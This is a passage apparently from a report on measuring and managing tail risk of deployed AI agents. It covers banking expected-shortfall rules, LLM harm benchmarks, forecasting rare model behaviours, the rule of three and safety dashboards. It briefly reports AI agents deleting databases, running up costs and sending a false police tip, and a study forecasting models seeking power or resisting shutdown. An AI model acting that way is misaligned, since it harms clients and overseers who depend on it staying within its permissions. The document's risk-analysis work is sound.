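The Basel Committee faced this choice in its rules on trading losses, which are separate from the operational-loss rules described earlier. Banks had used value at risk to help calculate the capital they needed against falls in the market. According to the Committee, the capital required for trading was too small to absorb losses in the 2007–08 financial crisis.

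The Basel Committee proposed moving to expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) and adopted the change in January 2016. The Committee said in its 2016 announcement that the new measure would help ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'". A later version of the rules, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), kept expected shortfall and set 1 January 2022 as the effective date.

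The BIS text of the rules requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall every day for the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The older measure used the 99th percentile. For a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. They can differ greatly when the tail is heavy: for the Pareto distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, the expected shortfall of the worst 2.5% is more than three times the 99th percentile.

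The change from a percentile to expected shortfall made the models harder to check. To backtest a model, a bank compares its past forecasts with what happened. Losses should exceed a correct 99th percentile on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times in a year of 250 days, so the bank only needs to count the days when they do. To check expected shortfall, it must also judge whether the average loss in the tail is the right size. The worst 2.5% of a year's trading days is only about six days, and one extreme loss among them can largely determine the average.

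For this reason, banks still backtest their models with value at risk, even though expected shortfall determines the capital requirement. The BIS guidance uses one-day measures because a bank's portfolio can change substantially over several days, making comparison with the original forecast meaningless. An AI operator has a similar problem when an update changes the agent during the measurement period.

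In a simple backtest of the support agent's expected shortfall, a correct forecast of $115 for the worst 1% of tasks would look wrong every month, because the recorded figure would be either about $40 or at least $790. In nine months out of ten, a reviewer would conclude that the forecast was too pessimistic. The reviewer could test the forecast only over many years, or by checking the assumptions behind it, such as the estimated chance and cost of a severe failure.

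### Tail measures in tests of language models

Researchers have begun to use expected shortfall to compare language models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models from 2025 or earlier. Three language models rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the ratings into one harm score per answer, then reported each model's average score and its expected shortfall for the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 answers.

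The paper's main results table does not support its conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. No two models in the table have similar averages and a twofold difference in the tail. Ranking the models by average or by expected shortfall gives the same order except for one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's average is about 3% higher (0.463 against 0.449), while Claude's expected shortfall is about 8% higher (3.782 against 3.499).

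The choice of judges mattered more than the choice of measure. The reported rank correlation implies that three pairs of models changed places when the researchers left out either Claude or Gemini as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest harm score, was also a judge, as was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and warn that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer.

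The same table shows why the share of total harm that comes from the worst cases is a poor measure of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5's worst 5% of answers account for about 53% of its total harm score, compared with about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest average and the lowest expected shortfall, but it looks the worst by this measure because its other answers contributed so little harm.

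The close agreement between the rankings doesn't mean that averages are enough for deployed agents. The prompts were chosen to provoke harmful answers, so harm was fairly common, and no answer could cause a loss thousands of times larger than the rest. In such a test, the average and the tail largely reflect the same behaviour. An agent's deletions and payments may be very different from its ordinary mistakes, and 901 prompts are far too few to reveal the rarest failures.

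Other researchers use expected shortfall to control a model's output instead of only measuring it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, start with a cheap automatic score that disagrees with human judgement to an unknown degree. They use human ratings to find a safe cutoff for that score:

1. The model writes many answers to each prompt in a calibration set, and people rate how harmful the answers are.
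2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps the answers whose automatic score is below it and records the worst human rating among them.
3. It estimates the expected shortfall of those worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error, about 1.64 standard errors for 95% confidence.
4. It chooses the highest cutoff for which this upper estimate stays within the target, provided that every lower cutoff does too.

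Once deployed, the model generates answers until one scores below the cutoff, or it declines to respond. With 95% confidence, the expected shortfall stays within the target even if the automatic score doesn't match human opinion well. In that case, though, the method takes more computation because the model has to discard more answers.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic language, using Llama 2 7B. They calibrated the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. All three versions of the method kept expected shortfall within the target. The version they recommend was the least cautious and discarded the fewest answers, but its guarantee holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The other two have guarantees for samples of any size.

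The experiment was easier than most deployments. An existing toxicity model rated the answers instead of people, the most extreme tail was the worst 10%, and toxicity scores have a fixed maximum. The guarantee also applies only if future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. If the support agent's operator calibrated a similar filter on 6,000 tasks, the set would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a severe failure. The filter could help with common problems, such as rude replies, but it would offer little assurance about deleted databases.

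Expected shortfall can also guide training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that limits on a model's average harm allow very safe answers to offset harmful ones. They trained models to improve their worst answers and let users choose what share of answers counts as the worst. In their tests, one adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each setting.

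### Where high percentiles work well

High percentiles are most useful when data are plentiful and something limits the harm beyond them. Response time usually meets both conditions. With 200,000 tasks a month, the support agent has 2,000 response times above p99, so p99 is fairly steady. A rise from 8 seconds to 20 would clearly show that many customers were waiting longer. If the software cancels any request after two minutes, no wait can be hundreds of times longer than p99.

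A percentile is also less sensitive to bad data than expected shortfall is. If a faulty clock records one response as taking three years, p99 hardly changes, but the expected shortfall of the worst 1% rises by about 13 hours. The percentile is therefore the better choice for monitoring ordinary service.

The p99 of spending per run is more informative if the operator sets a hard limit on that spending. With a limit of $5 and a p99 of $2, a manager knows that 99% of runs cost $2 or less and that the rest can't cost much more than $5. Without a limit, the p99 could still be $2 even if one run ended like the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill, because a single run among thousands would barely affect it.

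## Estimating severe failures that have not yet happened

The measures in the previous section summarize past losses. A company whose agent has never failed severely has no severe losses to summarize, but it must still decide what permissions to give the agent and how much money to hold in reserve. The length of the clean record and test results provide some evidence. For losses that no test can reproduce, the company must rely on informed judgement.

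### What a clean record proves

As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from one series can still happen, and recommended the rule of three: after n operations without a given complication, its probability could still be as high as 3/n.

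To derive the rule for an AI agent, suppose every task has the same small probability p of a severe failure. The chance that n tasks all avoid one is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30.

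The support agent handles 2.4 million tasks a year. After a year with no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on its severe failure rate is 3 in 2.4 million, or 1 in 800,000. At $1.5 million each, severe failures could still cost an average of about $1.88 a task, more than four times the operating cost of $0.40.

| Clean record | Highest failure rate still plausible | Severe-loss cost per task at that rate |
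|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 67,000 | $22.50 |
| 1 year | 1 in 800,000 | $1.88 |
| 5 years | 1 in 4 million | $0.38 |
| 19 years | 1 in 15 million | $0.10 |

The $1.88 is an upper bound, and treating it as the expected cost can lead to bad decisions. Severe failures actually cost the support agent's operator $0.75 a task, so a manager who planned around $1.88 might pay $1.50 a task for a safeguard that saves $0.75. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations.

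*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent could fail severely in four ways, each costing $1.5 million, and none has happened in a year. Four separate bounds of $1.88 a task add up to $7.50. But the agent has completed 2.4 million tasks without any severe failure, so the bound for all four together is still $1.88.

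An analyst can get an estimate instead of a bound by combining the record with a prior, a statement of which failure rates seemed plausible beforehand. Even priors meant to express no knowledge can give different estimates. After the clean year, two common ones, the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, give average severe-loss costs of $0.63 and $0.31 a task. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using all the information available. For example, suppose similar agents elsewhere have had two severe failures in 2 million tasks. If the company gives that record the same weight as its own, it has two failures in 4.4 million tasks, or about $0.68 a task. This estimate depends on how similar the other agents are, and would be too high if they had wider permissions.

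### Updates, shared causes and hidden failures

The rule of three assumes that tasks fail independently, that the system and its work stay the same, and that the company detects every severe failure. AI deployments often break all of these assumptions.

Updates can invalidate most of a clean record. If the company replaces the agent's model every month, only the latest month of tasks comes from the current version, and the bound is $22.50 a task instead of $1.88. The company can count earlier tasks only if it has good reason to think the update did not make severe failures more likely. A new greeting for customers might meet that condition, but a new model or a new permission would not. The same problem arises if the agent starts working for larger clients.

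A shared cause also raises the bound. Suppose severe failures come only in threes, as in the earlier example of a faulty update. A clean year then rules out a rate above about three such bursts a year. Each burst costs $4.5 million, so the bound is $5.63 a task. Some failures can happen only on special occasions, such as when accounts are closed at year-end. For these failures, a clean year is a single trial, however many tasks it contains, and the chance of failure next time could be as high as 95%.

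Hidden failures have a similar effect. If the company detects only half of its severe failures, the bound doubles to $3.75. If failures take two months to surface, the last two months of tasks provide no evidence yet, and the bound after a year with no observed severe failures is $2.25.

None of these adjustments addresses the size of a loss, and a clean record doesn't show how much the first severe failure will cost. If that failure could cost $15 million, the bound after a clean year would be $18.75 a task.

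### Forecasting from a small test

A company usually wants evidence before it deploys an agent. In an ordinary test, the tester tries each query once and records whether the model misbehaved. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, then by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is far too high for a system that will handle millions of queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from the same number of queries. A model's answers vary, so a query that looks harmless on one attempt may still have a small chance of producing bad behaviour. Their method uses those chances:

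1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model produces the behaviour. Testers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or repeat the query many times and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out what share of the queries scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the shares run from 1 in 1,000 for the top score to 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
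4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of those shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert that score back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the worst query among n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. It shows that the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises.

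Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its probability of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.8 | 11% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with about a one-in-nine chance of causing the behaviour each time it is tried.

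The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for hazardous information. They generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics and measured the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They then used small groups of queries to forecast that probability for the worst query in much larger groups.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a system look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal distribution to all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time. Its fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which can be a poor guide to the worst ones.

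The gap between the two methods was wider when the researchers forecast how often a query would exceed a chosen danger level that no test query had reached. The straight line was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the lognormal fit by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

Across all test sizes, about seven in ten forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten, which is still a wide margin. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by factors in the thousands. The probabilities were mostly tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000.

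The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for the model and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit. Companies most need a forecast when no test instructions have made the bad choice more likely than the good one. The method's advantage was smaller in those cases, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the lognormal fit.

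A harmful answer can also become likely over many queries even if no single query is high-risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and the straight line was again more accurate than the lognormal fit.

The forecasts have no margins of error, and they depend on future queries resembling the test queries, which would no longer hold if customers found new uses for an agent or attackers adapted to it. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for a billion queries rely on the line staying straight far beyond the range the researchers checked.

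To use the method, the support agent's operator could run 1,000 realistic tasks 100 times each on a test copy of its systems, which would cost about $40,000. The operator should count attempted wrong deletions, because completed ones would be too rare. Even then, 100 repetitions would seldom distinguish a task with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure from one with no chance, and fitting the line requires ten tasks with a measurable probability of failure.

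### Finding rarer behaviour with fewer runs

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of repetitions needed. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

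Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in five. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 100 harmful answers. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

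In tests on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating each request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was tried 10,000 times.

Harmless-looking changes in wording also shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewrite. So a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the risk will be low for the next customer's wording.

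Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good accuracy. They split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. This probably made prediction easier than it would be for requests from new customers.

A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's weights. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered only single answers from models without extended reasoning. The researchers suggest how to extend the method to longer exchanges but did not test this, which matters for agents because they may take dozens of steps before deleting anything.

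Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers, so their method also works on rented models. It searches for increasingly severe behaviour while keeping track of how rare that behaviour is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution and rate the severity of each answer.
2. Keep the worst 10% and note the severity at which they begin.
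3. Make small changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the severity above that level, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the prompts reach the target severity.
5. Multiply that final share by one-tenth for each round of selection.

The researchers used the method to study runaway answers, which waste money. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group of prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The search required generating 3,700 answers, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of that length.

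For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly every run that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance and the model returned no text, so a customer would have received nothing for the most expensive runs.

These figures are not forecasts for real customers, because the prompts were short strings of tokens, chosen with the help of a second model, and looked nothing like ordinary requests. Changing the second model changed some estimates a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues present their results as reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The method agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but the researchers did not check it for much rarer events. The method is better suited to comparing an agent's current model with a proposed replacement on the same prompts, which would help with the problem of updates.

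### Judging losses that no test reproduces

A test copy can show that an agent tries to delete a database, but not how many clients would sue. For such losses, a company can use scenario analysis, in which people describe a possible event and judge its cost and frequency from the available evidence. The support agent's operator might record one scenario like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes a client's live records and the backup during a routine task |
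| Largest loss | $1.5 million for one client, $60 million if it reaches all 40 |
| Frequency | 0.12 to 1.2 times a year for a single client |
| Evidence | Six mistaken deletion requests last year, all stopped in time |
| Judged by | Head of operations and a database engineer, challenged by the finance director |
| Date and version | 3 March, agent version 14 |

The event should be described specifically enough that two people would picture the same thing. "Data loss" could mean one missing order or the end of a client's business, and a single cost estimate can't usefully cover both.

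The largest loss depends on what the agent can reach. In this example, its access token covers the databases of 40 clients. Losing one client's data would cost $1.5 million, so losing all of it would cost $60 million, or 15 times the company's reserve. If the company issued a separate token for each client, one task could damage only one client. That limit would not depend on how the model behaves, so it would still hold after a model update. The company should still test it, because the token in the PocketOS case had far broader permissions than its owner realised.

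People find it hard to judge directly how often a rare disaster will happen. It is easier to break the event into parts and use records for the common ones. Here, the agent made six mistaken deletion requests in a year. The reviewers think the safeguards would miss between 2% and 20% of such requests, which gives 0.12 to 1.2 disasters a year, or an expected cost of $0.08 to $0.75 a task. A year without a disaster is consistent with this range, since it rules out only rates above about three a year.

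The record should name the people who made the judgement so that others can question them and later compare their estimates with events. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to US bank regulators, makes a similar case for evidence about the condition of a bank's operations. According to the letter, such evidence always involves some judgement, and the question is whether people can limit that judgement, support it with evidence, challenge it and track its versions.

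Scenario analysis covers only events that somebody has imagined. For example, the instructions for the Claude model that sent the false police tip did not cover ordinary forms. Reading reports of other companies' incidents can fill some of these gaps. Limiting permissions is safer because it can also contain failures that nobody thought of.

### Whether the estimates are too unstable to use

Critics can reasonably object that all these figures are too unstable to manage by. Forecasts from tests can miss by a factor of ten or more, and the scenario above has a tenfold range even if its assumptions are accepted. A manager could also choose assumptions that support the answer they want.

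Banking provides the best evidence for this objection. Earlier international rules let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed to hold against operational losses, such as fraud and system failures. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed ending this. Its review had found that the models were complex and too varied to compare, and that they had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital. The final reforms, *Basel III* (2017), aimed to reduce excessive variation in how banks measured their risks.

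The replacement is a formula, set out by the Basel Committee, that every bank can calculate from its accounts and loss records. It first applies rates of 12% to 18% to a measure of business size. For a bank with a size measure of €2 billion, 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the second comes to €270 million. The formula then compares this figure with 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. If those losses average €18 million, the two are equal and the bank needs €270 million of capital. The requirement rises or falls with average losses.

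US regulators have proposed an even simpler rule, which would base capital for operational risk on business volume, with reductions for some activities that have had lower losses (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). If large banks with years of loss data could not produce tail models that regulators trusted, a company with one new agent is unlikely to do better.

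This is a strong reason not to let an operator's own tail model set a fixed figure such as a capital requirement, but a weaker reason to stop estimating the tail. Regulators needed a figure they could compare between banks and that banks could not easily manipulate. A company deciding whether to let an agent delete records doesn't need to compare itself with competitors. The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which supports removing the models from capital rules, argues that internal models and scenario analysis can still help a bank manage its own risks. The board develops methods for measuring such risks, so it has an interest in keeping them in use, but its distinction between setting capital requirements and managing risk internally is sound.

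The US proposal also treats trading losses differently. It replaces value at risk with expected shortfall, which "better accounts for tail risk", according to the Federal Reserve's fact sheet. Banks can check a trading model against market prices every day, but severe operational losses are too rare to check a model that way. Similarly, an AI operator can model token spending from thousands of runs a day, but its estimate of losses from deleted databases will rest largely on judgement.

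The bank formula would not solve the operator's problem either. It relies on average losses, which have the weakness described earlier, and on business volume, which does not depend on what an agent can delete.

The Risk Accounting Standards Board reports that Federal Reserve staff found that banks' past operational losses help predict future ones, and that the frequency of past losses is generally a better predictor than their severity. This suggests that an AI operator can put more weight on counts of failures and near misses than on a fitted curve of loss sizes, and use permissions to limit the largest loss.

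Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to make some decisions. In the deletion scenario, severe failures cost an estimated $180,000 to $1.8 million a year. Suppose a confirmation step for deletions costs $50,000 a year and prevents 90% of those losses. It would save at least $162,000 a year, so the company should adopt it even if the lowest estimate is right. The approval step described earlier costs $0.30 for every task, or $720,000 a year. It pays for itself near the top of the range but not near the bottom, so the company would need better evidence to justify it on expected savings alone.

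## Which indicators to put on the dashboard

An operator that records its failures and estimates its tail risk will have far more figures than anyone can follow. Chemical companies have the same difficulty, because small faults are common in their plants and explosions are rare. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, advises them to choose a few indicators that warn when a safeguard is deteriorating. An AI operator can do the same if it tests each candidate before adding it to the dashboard.

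### Four tests for an indicator

A useful indicator affects a decision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) links risk assessment, through thresholds and test results, to a short list of decisions: deploy or block a system, change its autonomy, send work to human review, or roll back an update. If no plausible value of a figure would lead to one of these decisions, the figure can be kept in a database and left off the dashboard. This is usually true of the total number of tokens processed.

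An indicator also needs enough data. The support agent has enough moderate failures to calculate a monthly rate, but too few severe ones. The dashboard should list each severe failure individually and otherwise use indicators that can be measured without any failures, such as what the agent has permission to delete.

Each indicator needs a threshold and a named person who must act when the figure crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework that lists unexpected patterns of use after deployment as a key risk but sets no threshold for acting on them. The review gave that framework 0% for numerical risk thresholds. An indicator may need more than one threshold. A risk profile for AI agents from the University of California, Berkeley, cited in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), recommends several tiers of risk below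 the intolerable level, so that people can respond before they have to stop the system.

Finally, an indicator should not improve when failures go unreported. An operator can lower the incident count by looking less carefully, so the dashboard should show it only next to the share of tasks that people have reviewed. If that share falls too low, the dashboard should show the incident rate as unknown.

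The oil company BP relied on figures about the wrong hazard. An outside panel concluded that companies like BP should not use personal safety figures to measure process safety, which covers dangers such as fires and explosions. It also concluded that BP's reliance on after-the-fact indicators had made deteriorating conditions harder to detect. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, points out that the panel sometimes confuses which hazard an indicator concerns with whether it moves before any harm occurs. The support agent's operator also needs to keep these questions separate, because a useful early warning about refund errors is not evidence about the risk of deleted databases.

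HSE recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for each critical safeguard. For a step that asks a person to confirm deletions, the leading indicator could be the result of a monthly test with a fake deletion request. The lagging indicator would be the number of real mistaken requests that got past the step. HSE counts near misses as lagging because they show that a safeguard has already failed, but they can still give warning before a loss.

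### Nine indicators for the support agent

The thresholds below suit a company with 200,000 tasks a month and a $4 million reserve. Another company would need different ones.

| Indicator and definition | Unit and period | Threshold | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average operating cost:** routine running cost divided by tasks, excluding losses | Dollars per task, weekly | Above $0.48 | Operations lead finds the cause |
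| **Cost per run:** p99, the largest, and the number of runs stopped at the $5 limit | Dollars and count, daily | p99 above $3, ten stops in a day, or any run above $5 | Duty engineer examines the runs, and pauses the agent if the limit failed |
| **Incidents by severity:** incidents at each level divided by exposure, with a 95% interval | Per 10,000 tasks, monthly | Over 30 moderate incidents, or any severe one | Operations lead considers a rollback, and withdraws the permission involved in a severe incident |
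| **Largest losses:** the five largest gross losses, each with its cause and status | Dollars, past 12 months | Any new loss above $50,000 | Finance director checks the estimate and reports to the chief executive |
| **Severe losses in a bad year:** estimated average for the worst 5% of years, compared with reserves and insurance | Dollars a year, quarterly | High estimate above the money available | Board restricts the agent, adds to the reserve or buys insurance |
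| **Near misses:** events that could have caused a severe loss, and what stopped each | Count and rate per deletion request, monthly | Any that only luck stopped | Operations lead adds an automatic check |
| **Irreversible actions:** the kinds the agent has permission to take, and the most that one could cost | List and dollars, at every change of permission | Warning at $1 million, limit at $4 million | Chief executive approves anything above the warning level and withdraws anything above the limit |
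| **Detection and containment:** time from each severe incident to its discovery, and from discovery to the end of the harm | Hours per incident, with a monthly drill | Discovery after 24 hours | Operations lead repairs the alert and repeats the drill |
| **Logging and review:** share of tasks with a complete log, and share that people have reviewed | Percent, weekly | Logs below 99.9%, or any deletion unreviewed after a week | Operations lead suspends deletions and marks incident rates as incomplete |

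A threshold should be far enough from the usual figure that the indicator seldom crosses it by chance. The support agent averages 20 moderate failures a month. At that rate, the count would exceed 30 by chance in about one month in 75. If the failure rate doubled, the count would exceed 30 in more than nine months out of ten. This calculation isn't possible for severe incidents, so a single one triggers action.

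The reserve determines the limit on irreversible actions, since one action that costs more than $4 million could bankrupt the company. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three common kinds of irreversible action: making financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Of the nine indicators, this one is the least likely to look better because of neglect, since it depends on permissions rather than reported failures. It can still be wrong if nobody has tested what an access token permits.

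The limit on discovery is 24 hours because the provider holds deletions for 48 hours. If staff discover a mistaken request within a day, they have another day to cancel it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats delayed detection as a measure of an agent's reliability, along with undetected high-severity actions, unnecessary overrides and the cost of human confirmation. Unnecessary overrides would be a sensible tenth indicator if staff began to complain that safeguards were blocking ordinary work.

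### Who needs which figures

Operators need operating cost, cost per run, near misses, detection times and the logging figures, because they can act on these within days. Executives decide whether the agent gets more work, so they need the incident rates, the largest losses, the near misses and the list of irreversible actions. They also need the logging and review figures to judge the incident rates.

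A board needs only one page, which should show the severe losses expected in a bad year, the most that one action could cost, the largest losses, and every severe incident with its detection time. Average operating cost can stay in the finance report. HSE calls directors and senior managers the main customers for information about whether risks are under control, because they are ultimately responsible for them.

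If nine indicators are too many, the p99 and largest cost per run should be dropped first. Once a spending limit works reliably, no run can cost much more than $5, and an alert can cover the case where the limit fails. Average operating cost could go next, because accountants already track it. The share of tasks reviewed and the list of irreversible actions the agent is permitted to take should be dropped last. Readers need the review share to interpret an incident rate, and they need the list to tell whether an agent that has had a quiet year could cause a $500 loss or a $60 million one.

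### One month with no severe failure

Suppose the company installs version 14 of the support agent on 1 March and sees no severe failure that month.

| Indicator | March figure | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating cost | $0.40 | No |
| Cost per run | p99 $2, largest $5, 31 runs stopped | No |
| Minor incidents | 99 per 10,000 tasks (95 to 103) | No |
| Moderate incidents | 1.1 per 10,000 tasks (0.7 to 1.7) | No |
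| Severe incidents | None (rate could be as high as 1 in 67,000 tasks) | No |
| Largest losses | None above $2,000 in the past year | No |
| Severe losses in a bad year | $1.7 million to $5.8 million, against a $4 million reserve and no insurance | Yes |
| Near misses | Two mistaken deletion requests out of 300: software blocked one, an employee found the other by chance | Yes |
| Irreversible actions | Refunds, emails and deletions; one deletion could cost $60 million | Yes |
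| Detection and containment | No severe incident; in a drill, staff took 31 hours to notice a fake deletion request | Yes |
| Logging and review | 99.95% of tasks logged; 2,000 random tasks and all deletions reviewed within a week | No |

The average cost, including recorded losses, was about $0.82 a task, and revenue was $1.20 a task. A manager who saw only those two figures would probably give the agent more work.

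The full dashboard shows that four indicators have crossed their thresholds, so the manager should refuse to expand the agent's work until the company has dealt with them. None of the four depends on a severe failure having occurred. The absence of a severe failure is only weak evidence that the risk is low, since most months have none.

The $60 million figure is the most urgent. Issuing a separate access token for each client, as suggested earlier, would reduce it to $1.5 million. That is below the limit but still in the warning range, so the chief executive would have to approve it.

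The company should also set an alert for deletion requests. Reviewing every deletion within a week helps count mistakes, but that can be too late to undo a deletion that becomes permanent after 48 hours.

The range for a bad year comes from the earlier scenario estimate of 0.12 to 1.2 mistaken deletions a year. A confirmation step that prevented 90% of them would lower the range to between $0.4 million and $1.7 million, well within the reserve. This assumes each deletion harms only one client, so it is valid only after the company separates the tokens.

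The two near misses in March are not good evidence that version 14 is worse. The agent made six mistaken deletion requests in the previous year, and at that rate two or more would occur in about one month in eleven. The company should still fix the fault that one of them exposed now, because nothing would have stopped the deletion if an employee hadn't happened to discover it.

### What Waymo's crash rates include and leave out

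Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a dashboard with many of these features. It shows crash rates per mile driven for each level of severity, with 95% intervals. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
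| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Separating the severity levels matters because most collisions are mild and would dominate a single total. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported to the federal regulator, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) refocused its site that June on the most severe outcomes, and it keeps the figures for minor collisions in downloadable files.

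The mileage also lets readers judge how reliable each figure is. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a standard 95% interval, the true figure could be as high as about nine, still some 85% below the human rate. In Atlanta, the site shows a 100% reduction based on only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. By the rule of three, zero observed crashes are consistent with an expected number of up to about three, so Waymo's true rate there could be higher than the human one.

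Waymo cannot easily improve these figures by leaving out crashes, because federal rules require it to report every crash that involves an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. It also publishes case numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from a research institute funded by car insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Waymo lists the institute as a research partner, so the study is not fully independent.

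Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

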